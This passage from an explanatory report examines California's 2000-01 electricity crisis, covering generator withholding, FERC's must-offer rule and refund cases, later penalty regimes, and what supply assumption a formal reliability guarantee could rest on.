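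Inspections were too slow as well. Dynegy had reported two units at its El Segundo plant out of service from 18 November to 4 December. On 4 December, the ISO interrupted nearly 1,500 MW of demand. A CPUC inspector visited the next day and noted no mechanical, safety or staffing problem, only that the units were starting up again. An inspection after the repair period can't establish whether there had been a fault, though the finding looks suspicious. Duke, another of the five, complained that CPUC staff hadn't taken up its offer to explain some of its outages, according to the Los Angeles Times' *State Finds More ‘Suspicious’ Plant Outages*.

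### The must-offer obligation of June 2001

FERC's *Order on Rehearing of Monitoring and Mitigation Plan*, issued on 19 June 2001, changed owners' obligations before an emergency by requiring anyone who owned or controlled a non-hydroelectric plant in California to offer the ISO whatever output they hadn't already scheduled or committed as reserve. Owners elsewhere in the West had to offer theirs in a short-term market of their choice, so moving power across a state line no longer helped a seller escape the rules.

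The order also limited prices. When California's reserves fell below 7 per cent, plant owners could ask for no more than the cost of replacement gas plus running costs, though they could try to justify a higher price. At other times, the ceiling was 85 per cent of the highest hourly price in the most recent shortage. That ceiling started at $108.49 per megawatt-hour.

A price ceiling makes withholding less profitable but doesn't necessarily stop it. In the earlier example of two large companies, withholding earned one of them an extra $435,000 an hour under a $250 cap. With a ceiling of $108.49, it would still gain about $95,000 an hour. If inspectors caught one case in ten, the penalty needed as a deterrent would fall from $4.35 million to about $950,000 for each hour of withholding. A lower ceiling therefore makes a must-offer obligation much easier to enforce.

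California had no rolling blackouts that summer, but the order can't fully explain why. According to a later FERC order, FERC first imposed the obligation on Californian plants on 26 April, and the ISO filed its rules for applying it on 11 May. The last two blackouts came between those dates, on 7 and 8 May, so by 19 June the state had already gone six weeks without one.

Prices had also started to fall before the June order. FERC noted that peak power at western trading hubs had dropped from about $170 to less than $55 per megawatt-hour during the week ending 9 June. It attributed the drop to much cheaper gas, fewer plant outages, lower electricity use in California and the state's long-term contracts. California expected to buy only about 20 per cent of its peak-hour energy in short-term markets that summer, compared with all of it before December. Outages may have fallen because owners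 had finished their winter repairs, or because they had less to gain from inventing faults.

Conservation alone probably prevented many blackouts. In *California Customer Load Reductions during the Electricity Crisis*, Goldman, Eto and Barbose (2002) found that monthly peak demand from June to September 2001, adjusted for weather and economic growth, was on average 4,200 MW, or 10 per cent, lower than expected. They compared the reductions with the ISO's reserves and estimated that customers had avoided between 50 and 160 hours of rolling blackouts.

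In April, NERC had predicted 260 to 700 hours of blackouts for California. Even if Goldman and colleagues' highest estimate is right, conservation doesn't account for the whole difference. The must-offer obligation and the new contracts may each explain some of the rest, or NERC may have been too pessimistic. The obligation made it a violation to refuse to offer available power, but the number of megawatts it added is unknown.

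### Two decades of refund cases

San Diego Gas & Electric asked FERC for an emergency price cap in August 2000. Eleven months later, FERC ordered refunds for sales from 2 October 2000 to 20 June 2001 and limited the evidence it would hear so that the parties could settle their accounts sooner. In March 2003, FERC expected refunds to exceed a judge's estimate of $1.8 billion. The next month, its chairman told Congress that the exact amounts would be known that summer (FERC).

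The case lasted much longer. In 2006, a federal appeals court ruled that FERC had wrongly excluded remedies for violations before October 2000. After a new hearing, a judge found in 2013 that 34,020 transactions in the summer of 2000 had broken the rules and that about 20,000 of them had affected prices. FERC's *Order Affirming Factual Findings, Directing Compliance Filing and Ordering Refunds* (Opinion No. 536, 2014) upheld many of those findings and gave several companies 60 days to calculate what they owed for conduct from 14 years earlier.

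A second case began with a complaint by California's attorney general in March 2002. Sellers had filed quarterly reports without the details of individual sales, and the state argued that this had hidden manipulation. The appeals court sent the case back to FERC twice. FERC's *Order on Initial Decision* (2021), issued 19 years after the complaint, concluded that the last two companies' poor reports hadn't hidden any manipulation or market power of their own, and ordered no refunds.

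Settlements were faster. California's *Attorney General’s Energy White Paper* (2004) valued the office's own settlements at more than $2.1 billion by April 2004, although $1.6 billion came from a gas pipeline company. That October, FERC's *Order on Settlement Agreement* (2004) approved payments of about $280 million by Dynegy and its partners. They also had to keep offering their plants under the must-offer rules and pay independent engineers to audit their outages every six months. The engineers would send their findings to FERC without showing them to the company first. For a safety specification, the audits matter more than the money because they can reveal how many reported faults are real.

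Refunds are a weak deterrent even when they arrive quickly. If a company gains $10 million by withholding and has a one-in-four chance of being caught and made to return only that money, it can expect to keep $7.5 million. To deter it, a regulator must take more than the gain. If refunds are delayed, the company may also fail before anyone collects. By April 2004, Enron had collapsed and Mirant had sought bankruptcy protection.

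Refunds also don't cover everything that customers lost. FERC refused to order refunds from sellers solely because someone else's market power had raised the price. In the example with two companies, the one that offers everything while its rival withholds earns $900,000 an hour, and it would keep all of that under this rule.

These cases are a poor guide to how quickly regulators would act today. FERC had no rule against market manipulation in 2000 and 2001, so lawyers had to argue about what the ISO's tariff prohibited. But a lack of powers explains only part of the slow start. The Attorney General found no record of any FERC enforcement action against a Californian generator before or during the crisis. In March 2003, more than two years after the January 2001 blackouts, FERC was only beginning to send companies questions about physical withholding.

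### What regulators can do now

The Energy Policy Act of 2005 let FERC punish manipulation with penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation. Inflation adjustments have since raised the limit above $1.5 million. FERC can also make violators give up their profits, which addresses the weakness of relying on refunds alone.

In the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's best-known case about offers by power plants, JPMorgan's energy-trading business used a series of bidding strategies between September 2010 and November 2012 to collect excessive payments from the grid operators in California and the Midwest. California's operator noticed the first strategies within months and changed its rules, but the traders switched to others. JPMorgan settled the case in July 2013 for $410 million, without admitting or denying the violations. The settlement came far sooner than in the refund cases,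 but the conduct had continued for two years, and the new penalties hadn't deterred it.

The European Union bans manipulation under a 2011 regulation called REMIT. Companies have to report their trades and promptly publish information that could move prices, including plant outages. Prompt publication tells system operators sooner how much capacity is unavailable, but it doesn't prove that the plant is broken. A 2024 revision gave the EU's energy regulators' agency, ACER, power to investigate cross-border cases, while leaving fines for manipulation to national authorities. The maximum fine for a company in the most serious cases must now be at least 15 per cent of its annual turnover. Companies that trade by algorithm must also have risk controls and notify regulators.

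American grid operators have market monitors who examine offers continuously. California's monitor took about three months to report on possible manipulation in August 2020, which is fast for an investigation but far too slow to affect dispatch.

Automatic limits on offers, such as PJM's, work much faster. The software applies them before it sets the price, so nobody has to prove intent or wait for a hearing. However, these limits don't add any supply.

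Must-offer rules now often come with capacity contracts. In California, retail suppliers pay plants in advance to be available, and their owners must then offer that capacity to the operator. If the owner of a typical gas plant under contract submits no offer, the operator's software creates one based on the plant's estimated costs. To withhold the plant, the owner now has to report an outage, which leaves a record that someone can check.

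PJM has a similar duty and heavily penalizes contracted plants that don't perform in an emergency. Even so, nearly a quarter of its generating capacity was unavailable during Winter Storm Elliott in December 2022, mainly because equipment failed or gas didn't arrive. The penalties gave owners a strong reason to perform, but owners couldn't fix frozen equipment in time.

The Department of Energy still has the emergency power under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act that it used in California. In May 2025, about a week before the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan was due to close, the department ordered it to stay available. It then renewed that order and issued others for plants facing retirement, and it continued to do so into 2026. An order that conflicts with environmental law can last up to 90 days before it needs renewal. Michigan's attorney general and environmental groups challenged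 the Campbell orders in court, arguing that there was no emergency.

These orders target planned closures, not withholding. They can keep a plant's staff and fuel in place, but like the orders of 2000, they don't stop the owner from reporting that the plant has broken down.

### What a proof could rely on

None of these authorities can investigate an owner in the seconds a controller has to respond to a sudden loss, and they usually cannot do so even in the hours before a peak. Only measures already in place can protect customers in time. A proof can therefore rely on some of the measures below much more than others.

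| Measure | When it takes effect | What a proof could assume from it |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve under automatic control | Seconds to minutes | The megawatts sold, less a measured allowance for failures |
| Automatic limits on offers | Before the price is set | A limit on price, but no extra megawatts |
| Must-offer rule with automatic offers | Before each day's market | The share of contracted power that plants delivered on past bad days |
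| Federal emergency order | Hours to days | That a plant won't close before the order expires |
| Independent audits of outages | Months | A measured rate of false outage reports |
| Penalties | Usually years | No particular amount of supply |
| Refunds | Years to decades | Nothing about supply |

The must-offer rule is the most useful of these for a guarantee of service, but the existence of the rule isn't enough. Let $A$ be the capacity under the operator's automatic control, $M$ the other capacity that owners must offer, and $r$ the lowest share of $M$ that plants have delivered when the operator needed all of it. To guarantee service at demand $D$ without drawing on other supplies, the proof would need

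$$A + rM \ge D$$

Suppose demand is 30,000 MW, the operator controls 3,000 MW automatically, and owners must offer another 31,000 MW. If plants delivered at least 90 per cent of that offered capacity on past bad days, the proof can include 30,900 MW of supply, which is enough to meet demand. If they delivered only 76 per cent, roughly the share of PJM's capacity that was available during Winter Storm Elliott, the proof can include only 26,560 MW and the guarantee fails.

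Because $r$ counts every failure equally, it suits the position that a specification should guard against lost supply whatever the motive. But a delivery record from years with plenty of spare supply is weak evidence of what would be delivered in a year when withholding would be profitable, and one bad winter is a small sample.

Penalties can't serve as a premise in the proof in the same way, because the possibility of a fine in three years doesn't imply that 2,000 MW will arrive tonight. At most, a modeller could use penalties to argue that the supply assumption will rarely be false. That argument would support a lower value for $P(e \notin E)$, the probability in the earlier bound that events fall outside the environment assumption.

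No one seems to know how much lower. An enforcement record includes only the cases that investigators have found. Someone who used FERC's record to estimate the rate of withholding in California in January 2001 would have found no cases. The state later submitted testimony to FERC alleging that generators had falsely reported mechanical problems on eight occasions during declared emergencies, and had shut down units to raise profits on another 22. These were allegations rather than findings, and the California Attorney General was a party to the dispute. But if even a few were true, an estimate of zero would be badly wrong.

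Penalties can still affect supply indirectly. Californian owners ignored instructions partly because refusing cost them little, and owners would probably ignore an unenforced must-offer rule too. If fines and audits make owners more reliable, an engineer will eventually be able to measure the improvement in $r$. The engineer would have to measure $r$ again whenever a regulator relaxed a penalty or stopped the audits.
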